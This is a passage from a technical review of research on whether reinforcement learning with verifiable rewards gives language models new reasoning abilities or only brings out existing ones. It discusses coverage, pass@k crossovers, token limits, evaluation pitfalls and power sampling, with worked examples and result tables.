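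Full-solution support predicted the results well. All nine versions that solved any held-out problem beforehand improved, while eight of the nine that solved none did not. Primitive coverage predicted the results less well. The versions trained on F and 300 mixed examples almost always failed G when tested on it alone, but they could use it within longer sequences and improved by 17 to 39 percentage points. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage improves a forecast based on full-solution support.

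Whether a model already knows the primitive operations may matter more for the supervised stage. After 100 mixed examples, the models that knew only F still solved nothing, while the models that knew both operations solved between 5% and 55% of problems with one attempt. Knowing both operations seems to have made each composed example much more useful.

### Why prediction loss is a poor guide

Chen and colleagues explain why the model that predicts text best may not be the best one to train further. Prediction loss depends on an average over all good responses, while later training depends on whether the model gives each of them enough probability to be sampled.

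Suppose an ideal source answers 100 questions correctly every time. Model A gives each of the source's responses a twentieth of the probability the source gives it, and puts the rest on nonsense. Model B matches the source on 90 questions, but on the other ten it gives the correct responses a millionth of the source's probability. The part of each model's loss that training can reduce is the average logarithm of the source's probability divided by the model's.

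| Model | Average log ratio (lower is better) | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 5% | 99% |
| B | 1.4 | 90% | 90% |

Model A has more to gain from reinforcement learning, even though model B has the lower loss and is far better with one attempt. When model A samples a group of 16 rollouts for each question, 56% of the groups contain at least one correct answer, so it can learn from all 100 questions. Model B will almost never sample a correct answer to the ten questions it still needs to learn.

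Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The models' average divergence from the data kept falling, but their coverage of good responses sometimes got worse. With large numbers of samples, coverage also predicted pass@N better than divergence did. They prove that next-token training can still produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the average loss. One reason is that small errors on each token add up over a long response and raise its total loss, even when the response is still easy enough to sample.

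The proof that coverage is necessary applies to best-of-N sampling. Chen and colleagues say that its role in methods such as GRPO is less well understood. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, come closer to answering that question by separating two costs: how many responses someone has to check, and how many the model has to generate. With the right exploration method, the number of checks can stay low even if the starting model rarely produces good responses. The number of generated responses can't. In the worst case, it is at least of the order of

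C = the largest value of q*(y|x) / p0(y|x)

where p0 is the starting model and q* is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. If q* gives a response a probability of 50% and p0 gives it one in a million, C is at least 500,000. The penalty also limits C. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, C cannot exceed about 22,000, the multiplier in the reweighting formula.

In the proof, the algorithm has to find the single good response to one question. It can either keep sampling until that response turns up or search blindly through possible parameter settings, which takes exponentially longer as the number of dimensions grows. Foster and colleagues also show that, under extra assumptions, exploring step by step can work with coverage of each token, a much easier requirement than coverage of whole responses.

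These results hold for a simplified model, roughly one in which training changes only the last layer. The worst case also assumes that practice on other questions doesn't help, so low coverage at the start doesn't prove that training will fail to find a solution.

### Separating the stages of training

To find out how far such help extends, researchers need to know what a model learned at each stage. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems. A program generated each problem from a graph of quantities that depend on one another, then turned the graph into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. They gave each training stage its own data and removed duplicates. They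 counted a solution as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right.

In the main experiment, pre-training covered 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. The model then solved nearly all problems in that range within 128 attempts, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to problems of different difficulty:

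- After any of these runs, the model solved more of the familiar problems at pass@1, but pass@128 did not improve.
- Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on the ones with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 percentage points.
- When training used only problems with 17 to 20 operations, the model's reward barely rose.

The results on the familiar problems fit the elicitation view, while the gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations support the creation view. The strict check on each step rules out lucky answers as the explanation for those gains. But 128 attempts is a small number, so some solutions may have been rare in the starting model rather than practically absent.

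The researchers also varied the pre-training data and found that reinforcement learning helped most when the data included a moderate number of the harder problems. When these problems made up 20% of the data, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. When they made up a larger share, the final model was better, but reinforcement learning added less.

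### How much earlier exposure is enough?

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning could extend skills to a new setting. Pre-training included zoo stories of every difficulty but only the simplest school stories, with two operations each. Reinforcement learning used equal numbers of zoo and school problems with up to 20 operations.

When school stories made up none or 0.1% (about 10 million tokens) of the pre-training data, the model did not learn to solve the harder ones. With 1% (about 100 million tokens), it learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

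The 1% figure is not a general threshold, because the content of the pre-training examples matters as well as their number. In another experiment, school stories again made up 0.1% of pre-training, but they covered the full range of difficulty. Reinforcement learning on zoo stories alone then improved performance on school stories.

Zhang and colleagues also report that, on harder school problems, the structures of the model's correct solutions increasingly differed from those in the zoo stories. They interpret this as the model creating new reasoning patterns. But a correct solution has to follow the structure of the test problem, so the result shows that the model could handle unfamiliar structures, not that it invented them.

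### What mid-training adds

The same team also compared mid-training, reinforcement learning and mixtures of the two, using the same amount of compute for each. Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token because the model has to generate responses and a reference model has to score them before the update. The team estimates that each reinforcement learning token takes five-thirds as much compute as a token of ordinary training. A run with 102,400 problems and six rollouts each therefore uses as much compute as mid-training on about 2.1 billion tokens.

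Mid-training and reinforcement learning both mainly used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On unfamiliar problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Giving reinforcement learning a small share of the training produced the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while a large share worked best on the harder ones.

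At budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, however, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although a mixture with 80% reinforcement learning still gave the best pass@1. So mid-training may mostly have saved computing time that reinforcement learning would otherwise have needed to find its first successes. Mid-training also had an advantage that matching the compute does not remove, because its data contained complete worked solutions.

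### Missing habits and skills taught too late

A model may know all the arithmetic a task needs and still lack the habits that would help it improve through reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%.

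The researchers looked for four habits in the models' responses: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. They then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen.

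Llama did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the habits. When the examples had empty reasoning or placeholder text of the same length, Llama's score stayed at about 30% to 35%. Correct answers and longer responses therefore probably did not cause the improvement. Further pre-training on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level, so the examples did not have to come from Countdown.

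This is good evidence that two models with similar starting accuracy can respond very differently to the same training. It also exposes a difficulty for Qu's framework, because a tester who listed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as the primitives of Countdown would have missed the difference that mattered.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, is more pessimistic about adding skills late in training. In Allen-Zhu's earlier controlled experiments, a model pre-trained only on error-free mathematical solutions did not learn to correct mistakes. Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters did not teach it to, and fine-tuning the whole model worked only if it lasted about as long as pre-training.

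Gandhi and colleagues fixed a similar gap with a short round of fine-tuning. This most likely worked because their Llama model was already trained on a lot of ordinary text, which includes people noticing and correcting mistakes, whereas Allen-Zhu's model was trained on data with no corrections. That explanation would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a little early exposure can make a large difference, although the tasks and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

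Much larger models can also lack simple skills after pre-training. Allen-Zhu trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them three people's birth years. Three more statements each said that a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The models then had to give the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and most models did little better. The best reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Without the added text, the same models could recall a directly stated birth year almost perfectly.

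This looks like what Qu calls limited composition. But Allen-Zhu tested only base models, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would fail to teach the skill. The model also seems to have to give the year immediately, whereas a reasoning model could first write down whose birth year it needs. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pre-training, well before the trillionth token, rather than saving them for mid-training or post-training.

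### Reinforcement learning before pre-training ends

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early in pre-training reinforcement learning begins to work. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. At the checkpoint saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Mathematics made up about a fifth of the pre-training data, so the model had probably already been trained on some 800 million tokens of it by then.

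Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some training runs failed to improve, and the reported scores come from the runs that improved. When successes are rare, chance may decide whether a run finds enough of them early on.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also changed the result. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-trained version of the model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning itself, causes the drop in pass@32.

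That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found crossovers in models trained on mathematics directly from base models. The two results may differ because 32 attempts are too few to reveal a crossover at 100 or more. Pre-training may also have included so many worked solutions that Alibaba's base models behaved more like fine-tuned ones.

On harder problems from the MATH benchmark, direct reinforcement learning worked less well. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pre-training greatly increased the gain from reinforcement learning. Using a model four times as large raised the scores before and after reinforcement learning but did not increase the gain.

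### Does the view predict anything?

The conditional view risks explaining every result after the fact. Its supporters can say the task was within the starting model's reach if training works, or that the model lacked some skill if training fails. To make a prediction, they have to determine before training whether the task is within the model's reach.

Zhang and colleagues partly meet this objection. They defined levels of difficulty by which problems the starting model could solve within 128 attempts, not by the outcome of reinforcement learning. They also advise training on problems that the model fails with one attempt but solves with several, and this advice can be tested in advance.

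Bansal and colleagues found that models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning also tended to have higher pass@k afterwards. This helps in choosing a starting model, but it barely tests the view that the answer depends on the starting model, since anyone would expect better models to remain better. It is harder to predict how much each model will gain, and Zhang and colleagues' pre-training experiment shows that gains need not rise with starting ability.

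Qu's protocol requires a forecast before post-training but offers no principled way to set the thresholds. Its test on held-out problems also gave the wrong forecast for Gemma. A better forecast would use the training problems and account for the length of the run. At Gemma's rate of about one success in 21,000 attempts, 200,000 rollouts would contain nine or ten successes even if the model never improved. At one in 100 million, they would almost certainly contain none. The view would be weakened if models often improved in the second case, or if models with reliable skills and plenty of early successes often failed to improve.

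So far, Qu has tested the framework only on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and on two operations that anyone can list. Ordinary mathematics would be a much harder test, because the same proof can be divided into skills in many ways. Unless researchers agree on the list of skills before training, they could choose whichever list fits the result.

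## Whether pass@k can mark the edge of a model's ability

The elicitation and conditional views both rely on pass@k at a large k to show what a starting model can already do. Supporters of the creation view can reply that one success in 2,000 attempts is too rare to count as an ability. Pass@k also has faults that make it harder to tell what it means when a starting model catches up with its post-trained version.

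### Questions gained and lost

Like Yue and colleagues, Wu and colleagues listed the questions each model solved at least once, but they drew more samples. They drew up to 8,192 per question in mathematics, up to 2,048 in most other subjects, and up to 16,384 on some puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection.

They mainly studied ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning and periodic resets of the reference model. Its starting model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

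| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

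Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some turnover would occur even if training changed nothing. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, both before and after training, then with 8,192 samples each time the question has a 23% chance of counting as gained and the same chance of counting as lost. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 48 gains and 175 losses, though it could easily explain 16 gains and 23 losses.

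The ratio of losses to gains also depends on how many questions each model could solve before training. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 questions and failed 841. After training, it failed 7% of the questions it had solved and solved 6% of those it had failed, so the rates were similar even though losses far outnumbered gains. Some of the 841 may have been out of reach for any model of that size, which would make the 6% more impressive. Still, ProRL solved 127 fewer questions than its starting model.

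### What catching up shows

The Reasoning Gym results, mainly from an earlier version of ProRL, include every possible outcome:

| Puzzle | One attempt, before and after training | Samples at the largest budget | Solved at that budget, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% → 96% | 2,048 | 100% → 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% → 18% | 8,192 | 100% → 100% |
| Graph colouring with 20 points | 0% → 88% | 4,096 | 90% → 100% |
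| arc_1d (transforming rows of digits) | 1% → 4% | 2,048 | 57% → 68% |
| boxnet (answers in a strict data format) | 2% → 10% | 16,384 | 34.5% → 49.2% |
| Leg counting | 4% → 28% | 1,024 | 40% → 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% → 84% | 1,024 | 100% → 88% |

In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. On the hard version, the starting model solved 88% of the puzzles within 128 attempts at each, and needed more than 1,024 attempts to solve the last one or two. The gain from training was therefore about an eighth of the puzzles at 128 attempts and zero at 2,048.

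A single success in 2,048 attempts may not reflect much skill, though. Suppose the task is to colour a network so that linked nodes differ, and the network has 15 links, no closed loops and three available colours. A program that picks colours at random succeeds with probability (2/3)^15, or about once in 440 attempts. In 2,048 attempts, it would succeed at least once 99% of the time. That would not show that the program can colour networks, or that training it to succeed every time merely brought out an existing ability. To show that a starting model had the ability, an evaluator would need to compare it with random guessing at the same k.

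Pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer. For graph colouring, a short program can do this by checking every link, so the starting model and the program can solve the puzzles together, though they may need up to 2,048 attempts. For a mathematics question with no known answer, a single correct response among 2,048 is of little use because the user can't identify it, and the most common answer will usually be wrong. Whether a starting model that catches up counts as having the ability therefore depends partly on whether the user has a way to check answers.

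The tasks where ProRL kept its lead are better evidence for the creation view. On boxnet, the lead grew from 7 percentage points with one sample to 15 with 16,384. But on the 20-point networks, the starting model was still improving quickly when sampling stopped, so a few thousand more attempts might have closed the gap.

Part of the lead may come from formatting. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles, while its starting model often wrote answers in a form the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the rules for reading answers more lenient before comparing the models. They suggest that the remaining gains may have come from training the model to coordinate steps it could already perform some of the time, or to follow the required format better.

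### Lucky answers

Most checkers in mathematics test only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but they too are more likely to reach the right answer by luck when k is large. Lucky answers may be even more likely on the family relationships task. If its answers are single words such as "aunt", a model could try all the plausible ones in far fewer than 1,024 attempts.

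In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter count, CoT-Pass@K. A response counts only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. According to Wu and colleagues, the case for reinforcement learning looks stronger under this count.

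Counting only right answers that rest on correct reasoning can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a starting model gets a problem right in 1% of attempts, but only a tenth of those answers rest on correct reasoning. A trained model gets it right in 0.6% of attempts, with correct reasoning in nine tenths of them. The starting model gets the right answer more often, but the trained model gets it through correct reasoning in 0.54% of attempts, compared with 0.1% for the starting model.

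| Model | pass@256, answer only | pass@256, answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92% | 23% |
| Trained model | 79% | 75% |

However, someone has to judge the reasoning, and a judge's errors also add up over hundreds of samples. A judge that accepts one flawed solution in 20 will eventually accept one from a model that writes enough lucky solutions. Still, luck probably isn't the main cause of the crossovers, since Yue and colleagues read rare successes by hand and found that most had sound reasoning.

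### Token limits

Evaluators limit the length of a response and usually count an unfinished one as wrong. The limit affects the two models unequally when one writes longer responses. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) tested DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from the same starting model as ProRL, on the same 1,000 problems with three length limits.

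| Token limit | Starting model's responses cut off | Trained model's responses cut off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | Trained model ahead at every k up to 64 |
| About 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Curves cross at k = 27, but the test cannot confirm a crossover |
| About 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Curves cross at k = 15, and the test confirms it |

With a short token limit, the starting model looked worse than it was, which hid the crossover. A short limit can also make the trained models look worse. On programming problems, a limit of about 2,000 tokens cut off 50% of the starting model's responses and between 61% and 82% of those from the trained models, DeepScaleR and ProRL. Both trained models then fell behind the starting model at every k up to 64, but neither did with a limit of 8,000. A reported crossover is therefore hard to interpret without the token limit and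 the share of unfinished responses.

### Too few problems

Some of the best-known comparisons use very few problems. Wu and colleagues report that, on AIME 2024, ProRL's starting model reached 93.3% with 8,192 samples and ProRL reached 83.3%. The test has 30 problems, so the gap is three problems.

A pass@k curve also looks more certain than it is. The estimates at k = 63 and k = 64 come from the same samples, so a dip across 50 neighbouring values of k is closer to one observation than to 50. Separate error bars at each k don't account for this correlation.

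At every k, Chen Yang's method averages the difference between the two models' pass@k across problems. It then randomly reweights the problems thousands of times, using the same weights at every k, to estimate how far the whole curve could move by chance. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. The method confirms a crossover only if the band is entirely above zero at some smaller k and below zero at some larger one.

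Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. It no longer met it after a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine. The curves for those four all crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74, but for three of them the dip could have been due to chance.

The tests could easily have missed the crossovers, so these results don't show that there were none. In the ProRL comparison with a 16,000-token limit, the method had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as small as the estimated one. Reaching 80% would have taken 8,000 problems instead of 1,000. Adding problems helps much more than adding samples per problem. For DeepScaleR at the same limit, and with the same total number of samples, 4,000 problems with 128 samples each would give an 88% chance of detecting the loss, compared with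 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 samples each.

For a cleaner test, Chen Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set, and allowed about 32,000 tokens per response.

| Trained model | Lead with 1 sample | Lead with 128 samples | Confirmed crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5 billion parameters) | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
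| ProRL (1.5 billion) | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

So some models do have crossovers, but they are small, and other models have none by k = 128. More samples can still reveal losses. With 8,192 samples, Skywork-OR1 failed 31 problems from the OlympiadBench benchmark that its starting model solved, and it solved none that the starting model failed. Skywork-OR1 also hits the token limit more often than its starting model, which may account for some of the 31 failures.

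### Why a better model can fall behind

Two AIME problems show how training can raise a model's average accuracy but lower its pass@k at large k. ProRL's starting model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one problem 105 times and the other zero times. Pass@128 counts a problem as solved if any of the 128 attempts succeeds, so the starting model gets credit for both problems and the trained model only for the first.

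DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 of the 1,060 problems in this way. Chen Yang reports that the crossovers disappear when these problems are left out. This is less informative than it sounds because the trained model's deficit at k = 128 is the number of problems it lost minus the number it gained, so leaving out every loss has to erase it. Chance also produces some of the losses. The starting model solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts, and ProRL never solved 44% of them. If the true success rate on these problems had been 1 in 128 both before and after training, 37% would still have gone unsolved the second time.

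Other evidence suggests that many of the losses are genuine. In the test with a 16,000-token limit, ProRL lost 22 problems, and it still hadn't solved 13 of them after 4,352 attempts each. Over 99% of the trained models' responses to the problems they lost ended in a properly formatted answer, so the models weren't running out of space. In the 32,000-token test, more than half of these responses gave the same wrong answer, compared with about a third on problems of similar difficulty that the models still solved. When given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, ProRL reached a correct answer in only 17% of attempts.

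Wu and colleagues found a similar narrowing across five mathematics benchmarks. ProRL became less certain about each token on average, but the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, meaning they became less varied. Models can word their reasoning in more ways and still settle on fewer answers. This may be why Yue and colleagues recovered so little of the lost coverage by making a trained model's tokens more varied.

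### Fine-tuning under the same test

Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison than Yue and colleagues could with their single distilled model, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset once with SFT and once with DAPO. The table shows pass@256.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After SFT | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
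| AMC 2023 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

SFT never reduced coverage, while DAPO reduced it on four benchmarks. With a single attempt, DAPO often scored higher, for instance 41% to 36% on Minerva. DAPO's two gains on AIME were one problem and two problems.

Longer training can reduce pass@k further. When the team trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO for 300 steps, its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model solved more problems at some intermediate steps than it had before training, but fewer by the end, so a study's conclusion can depend on when training stopped.

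Chen Yang made a similar comparison with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 samples for the hard ones. All four GRPO-trained versions fell behind the starting model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did, a difference too small to rule out chance at that k, though the method did confirm a crossover for one of the four. The fine-tuned model led the starting model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead.

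Only the fine-tuned models had worked solutions to learn from, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the extra information. The GRPO runs were also only 100 updates long.

### Successes too rare to see

A run of failures only puts an upper limit on a model's chance of success, and extrapolating from smaller samples doesn't remove this limitation. If a model solves one problem once in 1,000 attempts on average and another once in 100,000, then 256 samples on each will usually contain no correct answers to either. With 4,096 samples on each, the model has a 98% chance of solving the first at least once and a 4% chance of solving the second.

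Chen Yang used 256 samples per problem to predict the results at 4,096. The best guess was that one GRPO model would score above the starting model and the fine-tuned model slightly below it. The opposite happened, although the stated margins of error included the true results.

### Finishing, reliability and new problems

Pass@1 has problems of its own, because a higher score can come from finishing on time, making fewer mistakes or solving something new. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated these for 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each had gone through reinforcement learning from a model that already wrote long reasoning. The main tests were 300 physics problems and the 500 problems of MATH-500, with eight samples per problem from each model. The change in pass@1 is the sum of three parts:

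- Finishing is the gain from completing more responses within the token limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once a response is complete.
- Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the trained models' gain came from finishing their answers more often. Much of this gain disappeared when the starting models were given more tokens. On problems where the trained models had done better at 4,000 tokens by finishing more often, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%.

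Sixteen of the 20 models were trained with length limits that let their starting models finish nearly every response. In physics, these 16 gained an average of 3.2 percentage points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the study's four problem sets.

The eight-sample test can make a problem look newly solvable when the starting model could already solve it. If that model solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average, all eight attempts will fail 66% of the time. Shan Yang therefore took 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem and drew 56 more samples from the starting model. The starting model solved 87. Another 22 did not hold up when the responses were generated again, and nine differed only in the form of the answer, which left three. Including a second group of 23 cases, five of 144 held up, or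 3.5%.

Subtracting the reverse cases removes much of this luck from the average, since the starting model also solves some problems by luck. But reach then measures only net change. A model that gained 20 new problems and lost 20 old ones would have a reach of about zero, even though it had learned to solve 20 problems.

The rule that all eight attempts must finish can also hide new abilities. In about two thirds of the cases where only one model solved a problem, the other had at least one unfinished attempt, so these cases could not count towards reach. For ProRL's second version, counting such problems as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points, but that would include both new ability and problems the starting model could solve with more tokens.

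Shan Yang also looked for the decisive steps behind the trained models' successes. On problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts, a language model identified 26 such steps, and all 26 appeared in the starting model's responses. This is almost guaranteed, because the starting model had solved each of these problems at least once. A better test used problems that the starting model never solved and sometimes failed to finish, and only one of 57 decisive steps was missing from its responses. This supports the idea that the trained models mostly carried through steps their starting models could already write, though it depends on a language model's judgement of which steps mattered.

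All 20 starting models already wrote long reasoning, and many had learned to do so from a stronger model. The results therefore don't show how much reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a base model can solve.

### Does every gain have a price?

The losses at large k might be a flaw that better training could remove, or they might be unavoidable. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues for the second answer with a mathematical model. The model being trained has a fixed set of strategies and chooses among them with the same probabilities on every problem. If it picks strategy j with probability w(j), and that strategy solves problem x with probability s(x, j), its chance of solving the problem is

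p(x) = sum over j of w(j) × s(x, j)

Training multiplies each w(j) by e^(τ × f(j)), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here f(j) is strategy j's average success across all problems, and τ measures the amount of training. This shifts probability toward the strategies that work better on average.

The theorem first assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any update that raises pass@1 must then lower the success rate on at least one problem, because it takes probability away from some strategy and no other strategy can solve that strategy's problems. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best one on some problems, since a good all-round strategy could then replace others without lowering the success rate on any problem. Liu proves a version that allows other strategies a small chance of success.

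The second assumption is that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. If so, training makes the model less likely to solve these problems, and the starting model's pass@k must overtake the trained model's at some k.

For example, suppose algebra always solves 80 of 100 problems and a diagram always solves the other 20, with no overlap. Before training, the model chooses algebra 60% of the time and a diagram otherwise. Training raises algebra's share to 99%, and pass@1 rises from 56% to 79%. But with three attempts per problem, the original model solves 91% of the problems and the trained model solves 81%.

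If the second assumption fails, some problem still gets harder, but there need not be a crossover. Suppose instead that algebra solves 65 problems that diagrams don't, and diagrams solve five that algebra doesn't. On the remaining 30, algebra works a tenth of the time and diagrams never work. Training raises the share of algebra from 50% to 70%.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
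| Success rate on the five diagram problems | 50% | 30% |
| Success rate on the 30 hardest problems | 5% | 7% |
| pass@1 | 36.5% | 49.1% |
| pass@10 | 82.0% | 85.3% |

The trained model does worse on the five diagram problems in exchange for the gain, but it stays ahead at every k because the hardest problems depend on a strategy that training makes more likely. The theorem is therefore compatible with both models that show a crossover and models that don't.

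Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen what a language model solves without making it worse on other problems, but much of this conclusion follows from an assumption in the mathematical model that training can change only how often the language model picks each strategy, never how well a strategy works. If practice made algebra more reliable on the hardest problems, or enabled it to solve the diagram problems, performance on every problem could improve at once. The elicitation and creation views differ on whether practice improves strategies in this way, so a theorem that assumes it doesn't can't settle their dispute.

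The model also can't match its strategy to the problem. Liu proves that if each problem had its own strategy probabilities, idealised training would never make a problem harder. Real models fall between these two cases. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, a model that knew two strategies learned to use each on the type of problem it suited, and its accuracy rose on both types. The trade-off in the theorem applies only to the extent that a model can't tell which problems need which strategy.

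## Whether the gains can be reproduced without training the model

If post-training only makes existing solutions more likely, as the elicitation view holds, then changing how the base model generates text should produce much of the same gain with less compute. Researchers have tried changing the sampling rule, fixing the first word of the response, using some words from the trained model, and adjusting the base model's internal activity. Several of these experiments recover most of the gain, but they support the elicitation view only if the ability was already in the base model rather than supplied by the intervention.

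### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match reinforcement learning by sampling alone. Their method, power sampling, draws responses from the distribution

q(y) = p(y)^α / Z

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole response y, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With α = 4, the value they used, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The formula doesn't use correct answers, so power sampling helps only if the base model tends to give correct responses more probability than wrong ones.

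Reward training can make a rare correct response more likely than a common wrong one, but power sampling widens the gap between them. A wrong response that starts out 500 times as likely as the correct one ends up more than 60 billion times as likely. Power sampling can therefore fail on a problem that the base model sometimes solves.

Power sampling also differs from sampling at a low temperature. A temperature of 0.25 raises each token's probability to the fourth power, one token at a time, without regard to what comes later. Suppose a model has two ways to begin a solution. It picks the first 40% of the time and then always continues in the same way. It picks the second 60% of the time and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each of these three responses has a probability of 20%. Low-temperature sampling compares 0.4^4 with 0.6^4 and picks the first beginning only 16% of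 the time. Power sampling applies the same exponent to complete responses, so it compares 0.4^4 with three times 0.2^4. It picks the first beginning 84% of the time because that beginning leads to the most probable complete response.

Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two responses' probabilities:

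1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest.
3. The program computes (p(new)/p(old))^4 and multiplies it by a correction for how easily the model proposes each version from the other. If the result is 1 or more, it keeps the new version. Otherwise, the result is the probability of keeping it.
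4. After ten such revisions, the model adds the next block. Later revisions can still change earlier blocks.

With enough revisions, the responses follow the target distribution. Ten revisions per block only approximate it and still use about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical MATH-500 response.

The table compares the results with those of GRPO on MATH problems. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems introduced with Codex.

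| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

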